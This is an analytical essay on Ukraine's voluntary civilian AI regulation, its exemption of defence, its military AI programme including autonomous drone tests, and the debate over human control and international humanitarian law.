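# Ukraine's light-touch civilian AI regulation and its military AI programme

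## What do Ukraine's AI rules cover, and why is defence left out?

Ukraine has no statute on artificial intelligence (AI). The government steers civilian AI with soft law, meaning non-binding tools such as guidelines and codes of conduct, and intends to add a binding law later. Its plans for both exclude AI in the defence sector. The Ministry of Digital Transformation, created in 2019, is in charge of this policy. It also runs Diia, the app and portal where citizens order official documents and pay fines, and in 2023 it co-founded Brave1, a state platform for defence technology companies.

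Russia has waged a full-scale war on Ukraine since February 2022, and Ukraine has been a candidate for European Union membership since June of that year. These two facts explain much of Ukraine's AI policy. Candidates must bring their laws into line with the EU's, which since 2024 have included the AI Act, a binding regulation that sets duties according to risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, places heavy obligations on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and imposes few requirements on the rest.

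### A roadmap in two stages

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (Мінцифра) presented its roadmap for AI regulation, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні*, in October 2023. Its goals ranged from protecting human rights to building Ukraine's brand as a digital nation, and the ministry promised to prepare the industry before any law came in. The ministry's launch announcement, *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), also discussed military uses. In it, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister and later minister of defence, called the use of AI in military technology "especially important", citing its use in tracking Russian troops and equipment, shooting down missiles and guiding drones to their targets.

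The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine set out the full approach in June 2024 in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*, a consultation document without legal force. The state would offer companies voluntary tools for two to three years, then introduce a law analogous to the EU AI Act. In the meantime, companies must still follow existing law. Data protection legislation gives people some protection against automated decisions that have legal consequences for them, and the International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* notes that current intellectual property law applies to AI-generated content.

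The human rights impact assessment is the first of the voluntary tools because others depend on its result. A company or agency answers a set of questions to rate a product's effect on human rights as low, medium or high. The ministry preferred to adapt an existing method and joined a pilot of HUDERIA, short for Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, designed HUDERIA to accompany its 2024 convention on AI. An assessor first screens the system's purpose and setting for risk, then consults the people the system may affect, judges how grave, widespread, reversible and likely each harm would be, and plans how to reduce the harms. The assessor repeats the exercise as the system changes. The convention does not cover national defence.

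A medium or high rating helps a product get into the regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where developers test a system under state supervision against all future requirements, with the EU AI Act as the standard. The legal news site SUD.UA, in *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026), reported the ministry's figures for one year, which were 90 applications and 15 products audited with the help of 23 experts. These are modest numbers for a country that had 243 AI companies in 2023.

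The remaining tools require less of companies. To get a label, a developer fills in a web form about the system's training data, algorithms and range of possible decisions, and chooses how much to reveal. The ministry compares the label to those on food and stresses that it is not a certification. Codes of conduct rely on reputation. The ministry suggested voluntary reports or quarterly meetings to monitor signatories, but conceded that it has no authority to demand reports without a law. Fourteen technology companies, including Grammarly and MacPaw, have since founded an organisation for the ethical use of AI. There are also guidelines for professions including the civil service, law, teaching and the media.

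The ministry proposed partnerships with the large foreign platforms, in which Ukrainian civil society groups would filter users' complaints and pass on the well-founded ones for priority treatment. It calculated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations. That figure is the companies' combined share of the market for generative AI models and platforms, and the White Paper does not show that violations are proportional to market share.

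### Why the ministry chose to wait

In public, the ministry argued first from the interests of business. In a June 2024 statement from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, Oleksandr Bornyakov, then deputy minister, warned that drastic moves could slow the sector down. The White Paper cites a survey in which 125 of 219 AI companies had their headquarters abroad, from which the ministry inferred that Ukrainian AI business is aimed mainly at foreign markets. Such firms will have to satisfy the EU AI Act anyway if they want European customers or partners. A separate Ukrainian regime would therefore burden them without helping them, while they would benefit from time and practice under the European standard.

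The second reason was that the state lacked the means to enforce a law. The ministry holds that an AI law needs a regulator that can stop violations as they happen, because a discriminatory system could otherwise keep running for months until a court ruled. A new regulator needs money and specialists. Britain had set aside £10 million just to strengthen its existing regulators, and the ministry thought Ukraine could not afford even a proportionate sum in wartime. The ministry argued that the state could not have kept track of every company that broke an early law, and so could not have imposed fines or bans for every product that violated it.

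The ministry also wanted others to regulate first. It reasoned that lawmakers could base rules for online trade on centuries of ordinary trade, but that AI in its present form has no offline precedent. Its rule was to "learn from other people's mistakes, not your own". The EU's move to delay part of its AI Act lends this approach some support. Економічна правда's *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують* describes an agreement to postpone the Act's restrictions on high-risk systems until December 2027.

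However, the ministry could not wait indefinitely. At a meeting in April 2024, EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova that they should not wait until accession to regulate AI. Ukraine would have to write the EU AI Act into national law before joining and have a working supervisory body by the time it joined. The officials set no dates for particular provisions, which left room for a law that takes effect in steps. In a survey that the ministry cites, more Ukrainians wanted an AI law (45%) than opposed one (14%), while 41% were undecided.

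### The defence exemption

This reasoning does not concern the armed forces, which the White Paper covers in a short passage headed "Defence Sector is Not Subject to Regulation". The ministry says there that it has no intention of proposing rules for AI systems in defence, and gives two reasons. First, restricting military AI by national law would put Ukraine in a "less favorable position" than Russia, which will adopt no such restrictions. Second, the ministry believes that responsible military use can be achieved only through international law, including international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. It has in mind a new convention or additions to existing ones, with an effective mechanism for overseeing compliance.

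Fedorov is blunter in his foreword, writing that "the defence sector remains unregulated" because of "the challenges of our reality", and that Ukraine should bring in more innovations that help it fight rather than limit such products. In the next paragraph, he turns to the risks that AI poses to human rights and presents the two-stage approach as the way to balance them, though only for civilian AI.

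The White Paper does not define the defence sector. A drone's targeting software clearly belongs to it, but the ministry left the drafters of the law to decide whether a data system that the army shares with a civilian agency does too.

### The EU's military exclusion

The EU AI Act also has a defence exemption, and defines it more exactly. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to systems that public bodies or private firms market, deploy or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on purpose, so the Act does apply when the police or a relief agency uses an army's image-recognition tool, even temporarily. It also covers a dual-use system if the provider puts it on the market for both civilian and military purposes.

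Recital 24 in the preamble gives two reasons for excluding the military. The first is the division of powers within the Union. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and the treaties also treat defence policy as a special case. The second is that public international law governs military activity, and the EU's legislators thought it the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

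The EU's appeal to international law resembles the Ukrainian ministry's. Its argument from the division of powers does not apply to Ukraine, because that argument concerns whether the Union or its members may legislate, not whether anyone should. The AI Act leaves national parliaments, such as those of France and Poland, with full power to make rules for military AI. Ukraine's parliament already has that power, and there is no other domestic lawmaker it could leave the subject to.

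A Ukrainian law that copied Article 2(3) word for word would therefore have a different effect from the original. The European text leaves military AI to national governments, whereas the Ukrainian copy would leave it to international law and any military rules Ukraine already has. Accession to the EU doesn't settle the matter either, because adopting the AI Act neither requires a country to regulate its army's AI nor forbids it from doing so. Ukraine therefore needs its own reasons for an exemption, and the ministry gave some without relying on the division of powers between the EU and its member states.

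### The bill of 2026

The timetable has slipped since the White Paper, in which the Ministry of Digital Transformation wanted drafting to start as soon as the EU adopted its Act and outlined a law that would adopt the European text in stages up to 2027. By October 2025, the ministry spoke of a culture of self-regulation by 2027 and European standards in legislation by 2030, according to its *AI regulation* (2025), an account of a workshop under an EU assistance programme. Ministry of Defence officials attended the workshop, although the rules under discussion were not to apply to defence.

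Fedorov had meanwhile become less enthusiastic about the European model. The 2024 foreword had presented future "identical legal regimes" as a way to attract investment. A year later, as NV reported in *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025), Fedorov told an audience that Ukraine's AI market was not developed enough to require strict regulation, though businesses needed some legal framework.

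Ukraine's bid to join the EU then moved its AI policy back towards European rules. According to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026), the European Commission set conditions for membership in March 2026 that include aligning Ukraine's AI legislation with European standards. In April Ukraine approved a national programme to adapt its laws to EU law, and this calls for a separate law on AI. By mid-June a working group of more than 100 people, including members of parliament and foreign experts, had held its first meeting and discussed the bill's concept and structure. SUD.UA reports that the meeting took place at a parliamentary committee, while dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* reports that it was at the ministry.

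Ukraine may start enforcing an AI law years after passing it. The Cabinet of Ministers' draft AI strategy, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, keeps soft law as the main instrument from 2026 to 2028 and moves to statutory enforcement, under a single digital regulator, only between 2028 and 2030. The Cabinet still lists limited oversight capacity among the main threats, and the regulator still needs a budget. The ministry's second reason for waiting therefore still applies, even though the period it was supposed to cover has ended.

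The mood at the ministry has not become more cautious either. In June 2026 Lev Shevchenko interviewed Roman Kyslyi, the new head of the ministry's AI centre, and wrote in *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє* that Kyslyi had explained why Ukraine cannot afford caution in the AI race. The wording is Shevchenko's, but it fits the draft strategy, in which the Cabinet promises to manage risks rather than avoid them.

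The Research Service of Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, is less comfortable with the voluntary stage. In *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчого регулювання використання технологій штучного інтелекту*, it observes that institutions, including the Supreme Court's staff and the National Defence University, have begun to write internal AI rules. It objects that such rules bind only the institution that adopts them and cannot replace legislation. It also cites the official deadline for the ministry to submit a bill to the Cabinet, which is the last quarter of 2026.

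No official draft of the government's bill had been publicly reported by August 2026, so it is unconfirmed whether the bill will exclude defence. The White Paper and the European model both suggest that it will. The draft strategy is less clear. The Cabinet wants a national system of risk classes that follows the EU AI Act but takes account of martial law and how the security and defence forces use AI. That could mean that military systems will be treated more lightly, or that they will be classified rather than exempted.

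*Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»* (2026), a full but unofficial draft law of unclear authorship, gives some idea of how a defence exclusion might look. It appeared online in May and is not the government's bill. Its first article exempts systems developed, deployed or used exclusively for defence or national security. The exemption does not apply when an agency uses such a system outside those purposes to provide public services or make decisions about individual civilians. This article evidently draws on Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. The draft would also make much of the ministry's voluntary stage legally binding, including by requiring public bodies to carry out a human rights impact assessment before they put a high-risk system into service.

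At least one legal scholar, Oleksiy Kostenko, wants the law to deal with the war directly. Kostenko, who heads a research laboratory at the National Academy of Legal Sciences, argues that the EU wrote its Act for peacetime and that Ukraine's law should reflect its own security needs, as Статус reported in *Європейські закони про ШІ не підходять Україні* (2026). Kostenko wants the law to include the principle that technology should make defence cheaper than attack, and gives the example of an AI-guided interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a missile worth a million. Kostenko also wants the law to limit the authorities' use of AI, so that defence technology does not become a means of excessive state control.

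## How does Ukraine develop military AI, and what rules apply to it?

The Ministry of Digital Transformation had been promoting military technology for about two years when it proposed, in June 2024, to leave defence out of Ukraine's AI rules. In 2022 Fedorov launched the Army of Drones, a programme to buy drones and train their pilots. In April 2023 the ministry and the Ministry of Defence founded Brave1, with support from the National Security and Defence Council. The ministry therefore had a stake in the exemption, because it was also responsible for getting new weapons to the front quickly, though its reasons may still be good.

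### Brave1

Companies and research teams submit proposals to Brave1, and successful applicants can get a grant, time at a testing site, legal advice and an introduction to military units that might use the product. By early 2025, Brave1 had evaluated more than 500 proposals and approved funding for over 70, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*. The article also lists more than 1,500 developers and 3,600 projects across Ukrainian defence technology, so on these figures most projects have had no Brave1 grant.

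Brave1 also plays a role in procurement. In September 2026 it and the defence ministry tested modules that automatically steer a drone onto a moving ground target. Six of the seven companies that took part passed and received a recommendation for purchase, as Головне в Україні reported in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026).

The state's most useful contribution may be data. Software that recognises targets has to learn from footage, and a start-up can't film enemy drones in combat by itself. The Brave1 Dataroom gives companies thermal and visual recordings of aerial targets, taken by day and night and in all weathers. More than 100 companies were using it, according to a June 2026 social media post included in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

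### Fedorov after the digital ministry

Fedorov moved from the digital ministry to the defence ministry in January 2026 and stayed for six months. He made dozens of drone deals with foreign partners and began to reform the military's structure and budget, according to *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up* (Livingstone, 2026). He left unfinished a plan to move all procurement to competitive tenders. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him on 15 July, the day after the prime minister resigned at Zelensky's request, and gave no public explanation at the time. Sources cited in *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine’s Defense Minister* (Osmanqizi, 2026) blamed a dispute with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities.

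Thousands of Ukrainians protested for weeks and called for Fedorov's return, but he went into business. Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*, reports that Fedorov announced a defence technology fund in late August and his own company days later. Alex Karp is to be one of the company's first investors. He heads Palantir, an American data analysis firm whose products Ukraine already uses in the war.

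On 26 September Fedorov presented the Army of Robots at a technology conference in Lviv. He described it as an "ecosystem" that would invest in companies, run its own projects and test products with the military, but did not say which organisation was behind it. It focuses on humanoid robots that could replace infantry in the trenches. Fedorov wants one to kill an enemy soldier within six months, and wants an assault without any infantry to succeed within twelve. He had signed the foreword to the White Paper 27 months earlier, and had since served at the ministry that buys the weapons such companies make.

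### What the systems do and where a person decides

Delta is a digital map of the battlefield that merges drone video, satellite images, geographical data and openly available information into one live picture that units share. The Cairo Review, citing defence analysts, reports that such systems have cut decision times from hours to less than 30 minutes for larger operations, and to as little as five minutes for local engagements. Delta does not carry out attacks. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Ukrainian officials said at a press event that AI helps to identify targets and plan attacks, but people make the final decision.

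Most attack drones need a pilot to steer by video until impact, and Russian jamming can break the radio link just before the drone arrives. Last-stretch guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot flies the drone to the area and picks a target on the screen. Onboard software then follows the target's image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Smith reports examining systems in March 2026 that still needed a person to choose the target but could then complete the strike under jamming.

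A person therefore makes the decision to kill, though somewhat earlier than a conventional pilot would. If a civilian walks into view after the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off. The military gain is large enough to explain why Ukraine accepts this risk. The Cairo Review cites a 2024 report that AI-assisted drones engaged their targets three to four times as often as manually flown ones. Use of the technology is growing, which may be making jamming less effective, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

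The next step is a drone that finds its own target instead of following one a pilot has already picked. Reports do not always make clear which kind a manufacturer is offering. According to the headline on the September trials, the drones find and destroy targets themselves.

Interceptor drones attack other drones, such as the Shaheds that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The crew sends the interceptor towards an approaching drone, and AI helps it home in. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives a best-case success rate of 95% with AI assistance and credits interceptors with almost 30% of aerial kills. Interceptors are cheap and save air defence missiles for harder targets. A person is supposed to verify the target in the final stages.

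Several private firms make or are developing interceptors. The Fourth Law, a company run by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, has presented an autonomous model called the Zerov-8. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a human only at the last step. The case for automating interceptors is stronger than the case for automating attacks on soldiers, because a mistaken interception is more likely to destroy a machine than a person.

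Ground robots are the least autonomous of these systems. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya with three aerial drones and two ground vehicles carrying heavy machine guns. No Ukrainian infantry took part, but people controlled every machine. Farrell writes that ground vehicles are "almost never autonomous robots in the true sense" and that a pilot usually drives them over a Starlink satellite connection. They carry supplies and wounded soldiers more often than they fight. Ukrainian units do not count ground as taken until soldiers stand on it, even after a robot assault.

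Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way. It measures how many weapons could one day carry AI guidance, but gives little indication of how many carry it now.

### The front-line test of 2024

In June 2026 New Scientist published Kokhanovskyy's account of a test that left out the human decision. The test took place in 2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Kokhanovskyy, a former professional gamer and games entrepreneur, had spoken to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy event in London.

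dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* sets out the sequence. The operators programmed ten quadcopters before launch to fly three to five kilometres, which took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area for targets and attacked what it found. There was no data link and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Operators later flew ordinary drones over the area to inspect the result and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

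The evidence for this account is thin. The drones sent back no video of the attack, so Kokhanovskyy's account of the deaths rests on the later inspection. The Ukrainian military did not answer New Scientist's questions. It is also unclear how closely Kokhanovskyy was involved in the test. Niles writes that the aircraft were Kokhanovskyy's and that his company has not repeated the trial. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, however, reports that his present company, Aero Center, took no part and that he has first-hand knowledge of the project.

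Later coverage made the story sound more certain than it was. Small Wars Journal wrote that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, and reported "a couple of soldiers" as two dead. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the test the first confirmed case of its kind, but an AI system wrote that summary based only on press articles. Two months after the interview, UNITED24 Media still described Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence.

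The account is nevertheless plausible. New Scientist also cited 2023 reports that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help, so attacking soldiers would have required little further technical development. Kokhanovskyy had a motive to advertise what Ukrainian drones can do, but he also admitted that the project has made no progress since. He blames government restrictions and wants them changed.

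### International obligations

The White Paper leaves military AI to international law, some of which already binds Ukraine. International humanitarian law applies to attacks with any weapon. The attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must take precautions. These duties fall on people, so a commander can't pass them to a drone. According to Kokhanovskyy, the quadcopters of 2024 attacked whatever they recognised as a target in a given area. Launching them would have been lawful only if the commander had good grounds to think the area contained no civilians and no wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects.

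Ukraine must also review the legality of new weapons before anyone uses them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which Ukraine has been a party since 1990, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For a guidance module, reviewers would need to know how often the software mistakes one object for another, and in what conditions. The Protocol leaves the procedure to each state and does not require it to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely check whether a review took place or how thorough it was.

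According to The Cairo Review, Brave1 does something similar. It assesses every project for compliance with Ukrainian law, humanitarian law and standards compatible with NATO's, and includes lawyers, ethicists and cybersecurity advisers in the evaluation. If so, military developers face a compulsory legal check, while the civilian human rights assessment is still voluntary. But the article cites no criteria, gives no example of a project that failed, and does not connect the screening with Article 36. Brave1 screens the projects that come to it, whereas the duty under the Protocol covers every new weapon the state acquires. Software may also behave differently after an update, which a single check at the funding stage would miss.

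The Cairo Review also reports that Ukraine has aligned itself with the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States initiated the declaration, which is not legally binding. States that endorse it accept that they should take steps such as conducting legal reviews, having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and building in safeguards, including the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not require a person to approve each target, but drones without any data link, like those in Kokhanovskyy's account, would be hard to reconcile with it because nobody could have switched them off after launch.

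### The defence ministry's reported ban

Neither humanitarian law nor the Declaration expressly requires a human in the loop. The Ukrainian defence ministry reportedly does, but the reports seem to conflict. UNITED24 Media wrote in August 2026 that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets. It also wrote in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons.

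The Ministry of Digital Transformation created UNITED24 Media in 2022 to present Ukraine to foreign readers, according to IMI's *Ministry of Digital Transformation announces the creation of an English-language media* (2022), so the outlet is not an independent observer of this subject. Babel reports that Fedorov announced it himself. UNITED24 Media's *About Us* page names no owner. An old copy of its Wikipedia entry, iiab.live's *United24 Media*, lists the President's Office as owner and the digital ministry as manager, but that may have changed. An outlet with this history has some reason to stress that Ukraine keeps humans in control and less reason to report that Ukraine lacks a policy, so the second statement, taken alone, is more credible.

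Both can be true. A ministry can use an internal instruction to forbid its units to use a weapon in a certain way. An official framework is broader, like the Pentagon directive that defines autonomous weapons for the American armed forces and specifies which officials must approve them. Ukraine most likely has the instruction but not the framework. This is unconfirmed, because UNITED24 Media describes the rules without giving their title, number or date. Tom's Hardware and Small Wars Journal also mention a ban without identifying an order, but both were summarising New Scientist. dev.ua, which also summarised New Scientist, attributes the ban to the magazine's sources in the defence industry.

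The reports also differ on what the ban covers. UNITED24 Media reports that it applies to full autonomy in general, and mentions interception in particular. dev.ua reports that the government forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack on enemy personnel. Under this narrower rule, a drone could choose and destroy a truck or a Shahed by itself, and only attacks on people would need human approval. That would fit the 2023 reports about vehicles and a dev.ua headline saying that Ukrainian interceptors have begun to shoot down Shaheds autonomously. Those interceptors would violate the broader rule. Without the text of the ban, one can't tell which version is right, or whether the ban was in force when the 2024 test took place.

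Ukraine may relax the ban. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the embassy event indicated the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the ban is an internal instruction, the ministry could relax it without a vote in parliament, and perhaps without telling the public.

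## Is it right to leave military AI to international law?

If the reports of a ban on full autonomy are right, Ukraine already limits its own military AI. In the White Paper, the Ministry of Digital Transformation argued against doing so. Its argument has three steps:

1. Russia will not restrict its military AI.
2. If Ukraine restricts its own, it will lose capability and fight at a disadvantage.
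3. Only international law, ideally a new treaty with effective oversight, can therefore make the military use of AI responsible.

Good evidence supports the claim about Russia. A Russian delegate argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons can do their tasks more efficiently and with less error than human operators, according to a meeting record of the UN General Assembly (2023). Russia also opposed the 2024 resolution on such weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls the resolution's goal "unacceptable". The claim about capability is true of only some restrictions.

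### What restraint costs

A ban on AI guidance for a drone's final approach would seriously harm Ukraine, because Russian jamming would stop more of its drones. The ministry had good reason to reject such a law. But a law on military AI could require testing, records and legal review without taking away any weapon.

The army has to test guidance software whether or not a law requires it, because a module that loses track of a truck and follows a tree instead wastes the drone. Testing takes time, and delays reduce the army's capability because each side keeps adapting to the other's jamming. During a six-month certification procedure, Russia could learn to defeat the module being tested. That is a reason to keep compulsory tests short and repeat them after major updates, rather than to have none.

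Keeping records is less of a burden. A drone without a data link can't send back data on what it hit, but its unit can note before launch who authorised the flight, which software version the drone carried, what area it was to search and what the unit knew about civilians there. Commanders need much of this information anyway to find out whether the weapon works. Russia could exploit such records if it captured them, so the army would have to keep them secret. Legal review adds no new burden, because the First Additional Protocol already requires it.

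The reported ban is further evidence against the ministry's argument. Limits on autonomy are the most likely to reduce military capability, yet Ukraine appears to have adopted one in wartime without waiting for Russia. The government could reply that the army lost little from the ban while the technology was poor, since the forbidden drones would often have hit the wrong target. Officials have reportedly discussed relaxing the ban, which gives this reply some support. If Ukraine drops the ban as soon as it significantly reduces capability, the ban will have shown only that national restrictions are workable when the army loses little by them. Even that would count against the White Paper, which rules out national restrictions of every kind.

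### Duties that do not depend on Russia

Each side in a war must follow international humanitarian law even if the other breaks it. Under Article 51(8) of the First Additional Protocol, one party's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Russia's conduct therefore does not excuse Ukraine from existing law. The argument that legal limits would put Ukraine at a disadvantage can apply only to new limits that go beyond that law.

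Existing law also requires national measures. Article 80 of the Protocol obliges states to give orders and instructions that ensure compliance, and to supervise how their forces carry them out. The Protocol requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify how long a drone may keep searching after its link fails or how often its software may mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. Officials in Kyiv have to set those limits. The White Paper treats international law as an alternative to national rules, but a state can hardly comply with international law without them.

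The ministry could answer that such rules belong in military orders rather than in a law on civilian AI. This division is sensible, and many states use it, but it justifies exempting defence from the civilian law only if the military rules exist. Ukraine appears to have no official framework of that kind.

### The case for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues in detail for new limits on AI that helps people choose targets and estimate civilian harm. The organisation wrote the briefing for talks among states in Geneva in June 2026. The briefing does not cover autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty.

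Human Rights Watch argues first that armies adopt AI faster than they can test it. The duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm assume that an attacker can foresee how a weapon will perform. Nobody can limit effects that nobody can foresee, so using such a weapon against people or objects is unlawful even when no civilian is hurt. AI makes effects hard to foresee because engineers can rarely prove that a machine-learning system will behave as intended. They rely instead on simulations and trials, which give only a partial picture, and they may be unable to explain a failure. Human Rights Watch concludes that developers may improve a system step by step, but not on the battlefield against real people, and that withdrawing a faulty system later is not enough.

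This is a serious objection to Ukraine's way of working, which depends on getting products to the front quickly and changing them after use. In raising it, Human Rights Watch cites reporting on the rush to field AI drones in Ukraine. It also warns that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, and cites Ukraine's decision in March 2026 to open its battlefield data to allies' AI models. That warning applies more to the allies than to Ukraine, because footage from the Ukrainian front is about the best test material for a weapon that will be used there. The footage still has to include civilians and their vehicles.

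Which precautions are "feasible" depends on the circumstances, so a soldier under fire may do less checking than a planner at headquarters. Human Rights Watch accepts this in the briefing but insists that an army may not create the time pressure itself and then use it as an excuse. If a command adopts AI to attack within minutes, it remains responsible for the checks it no longer has time to make.

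Whether Ukraine's time pressure is self-imposed depends on the attack. Russia sets the pace when a Shahed drone is approaching Kharkiv or a Russian gun is about to fire. Ukrainian planners have more time when they use Delta to strike a depot that will still be there in the afternoon. A quick decision that could be lawful against the drone or the gun could therefore be careless against the depot.

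Human Rights Watch also argues that decision aids can weaken the judgment they are meant to support. People tend to defer to a machine's output (automation bias), and they can't question a recommendation if they don't know how the system arrived at it. The main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to nominate tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. A human was formally in the loop throughout, but officers spent about 20 seconds on each name and often checked only that the target was male, according to investigative reporting that Human Rights Watch cites. Ukrainian officials' assurance that people make the final decision is therefore incomplete unless they also explain how long those people have and what they see.

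The harm that Human Rights Watch describes in detail took place in Gaza. It writes that AI target recognition and guidance are shaping the war in Ukraine, for example by lowering barriers to the use of lethal force, but it does not accuse Ukraine of any particular unlawful attack. The criticisms are mostly general but apply to parts of Ukraine's programme.

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that it helped to found, call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had ensured, among other things, meaningful human control, reliable and explainable systems, and data gathered without violating human rights. Both groups also want states to disclose at once how AI contributes to their use of force.

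The ministry's disadvantage argument is strongest against Human Rights Watch's call for a moratorium. Ukraine would have to stop using AI to nominate targets while Russia continued, with no exception for a country under invasion. Some of the conditions, such as explainability, may take years to meet. But the case for testing before use doesn't depend on the moratorium, and Ukraine could accept most of Human Rights Watch's other recommendations, including legal reviews, audits and a military doctrine on protecting civilians, without switching off any AI systems.

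### The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants a binding international treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. The treaty would require meaningful human control and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) names Ukraine as a place where autonomous weapons are already in use.

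The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting humanitarian law, has taken a similar position since 2021. It recommends that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand and predict, as well as those designed or used to attack people. States would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate, keep them away from civilians, and make sure that a person can supervise them and step in.

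The Red Cross position would leave Ukraine most of what it is known to use now, but would rule out much of what some of its manufacturers want to build next. If Ukraine's present ban covers only attacks on people, as dev.ua reports, the country already observes something close to the Red Cross's rule on human targets. Autonomous attacks on trucks would be harder to reconcile with the Red Cross position, because civilians drive trucks too. Interceptors that attack only Shaheds would raise fewer problems, although debris can fall on people below. The quadcopters in the 2024 test, as Kokhanovskyy describes them, would fail nearly all of the Red Cross's requirements.

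### Survival as a reply

Defenders of Ukraine's approach can answer its critics by pointing to Russia's invasion. Ukraine told the UN in 2025 that it uses the weapons it receives from partners to exercise its right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right allows Ukraine to fight, but humanitarian law separately governs how it fights, and applies equally to the aggressor and the victim.

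The closest thing to an exception is in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its "very survival" was at stake. They left that question open only for nuclear weapons and did not suspend the duty to spare civilians, so the opinion gives little support for a general permission to use untested drones.

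Andrew Hoskins, a scholar of digital warfare, is sceptical of both sides. He regards human approval of targets as largely illusory, but also expects a state facing an existential threat to use any means it has. The first view supports Human Rights Watch's concern about rubber-stamping and should trouble a government whose main public assurance is that a person decides. The second is a plausible prediction, but it doesn't show that using any means would be right. Ukraine's conduct only partly fits that prediction. The government has reportedly kept a limit on autonomy while fighting for the country's existence, though talk of relaxing that limit suggests Hoskins may yet prove correct.

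In August 2026, Oleksiy Kostenko proposed that Ukraine's AI law should favour defensive technology, which amounts to a different answer. He does not share the White Paper's assumption that national law can only hold the army back. A law could, for instance, speed up the purchase of interceptors while requiring more checks on weapons that search for people.

Defensive technology is hard to tell from offensive technology. An interceptor's software learns to recognise and pursue a moving object, and a developer could retrain much of it to pursue a car. A ground robot kills soldiers whether it defends a Ukrainian trench or attacks a Russian one. A rule based on targets would be easier to apply than one based on purpose, because an inspector can test whether a drone attacks only other aircraft. Favouring defence wouldn't replace testing or legal review, since an interceptor can still malfunction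 over a city.

### How Ukraine has voted

The ministry wants a treaty to regulate military AI, so one test of its argument is whether Ukraine has supported a treaty on autonomous weapons at the UN. Ukraine has had several chances to do so, and its record is below.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For, against, abstaining | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | For | Against |
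| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained | Against |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | Did not vote | Against |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | For or did not vote | Against |

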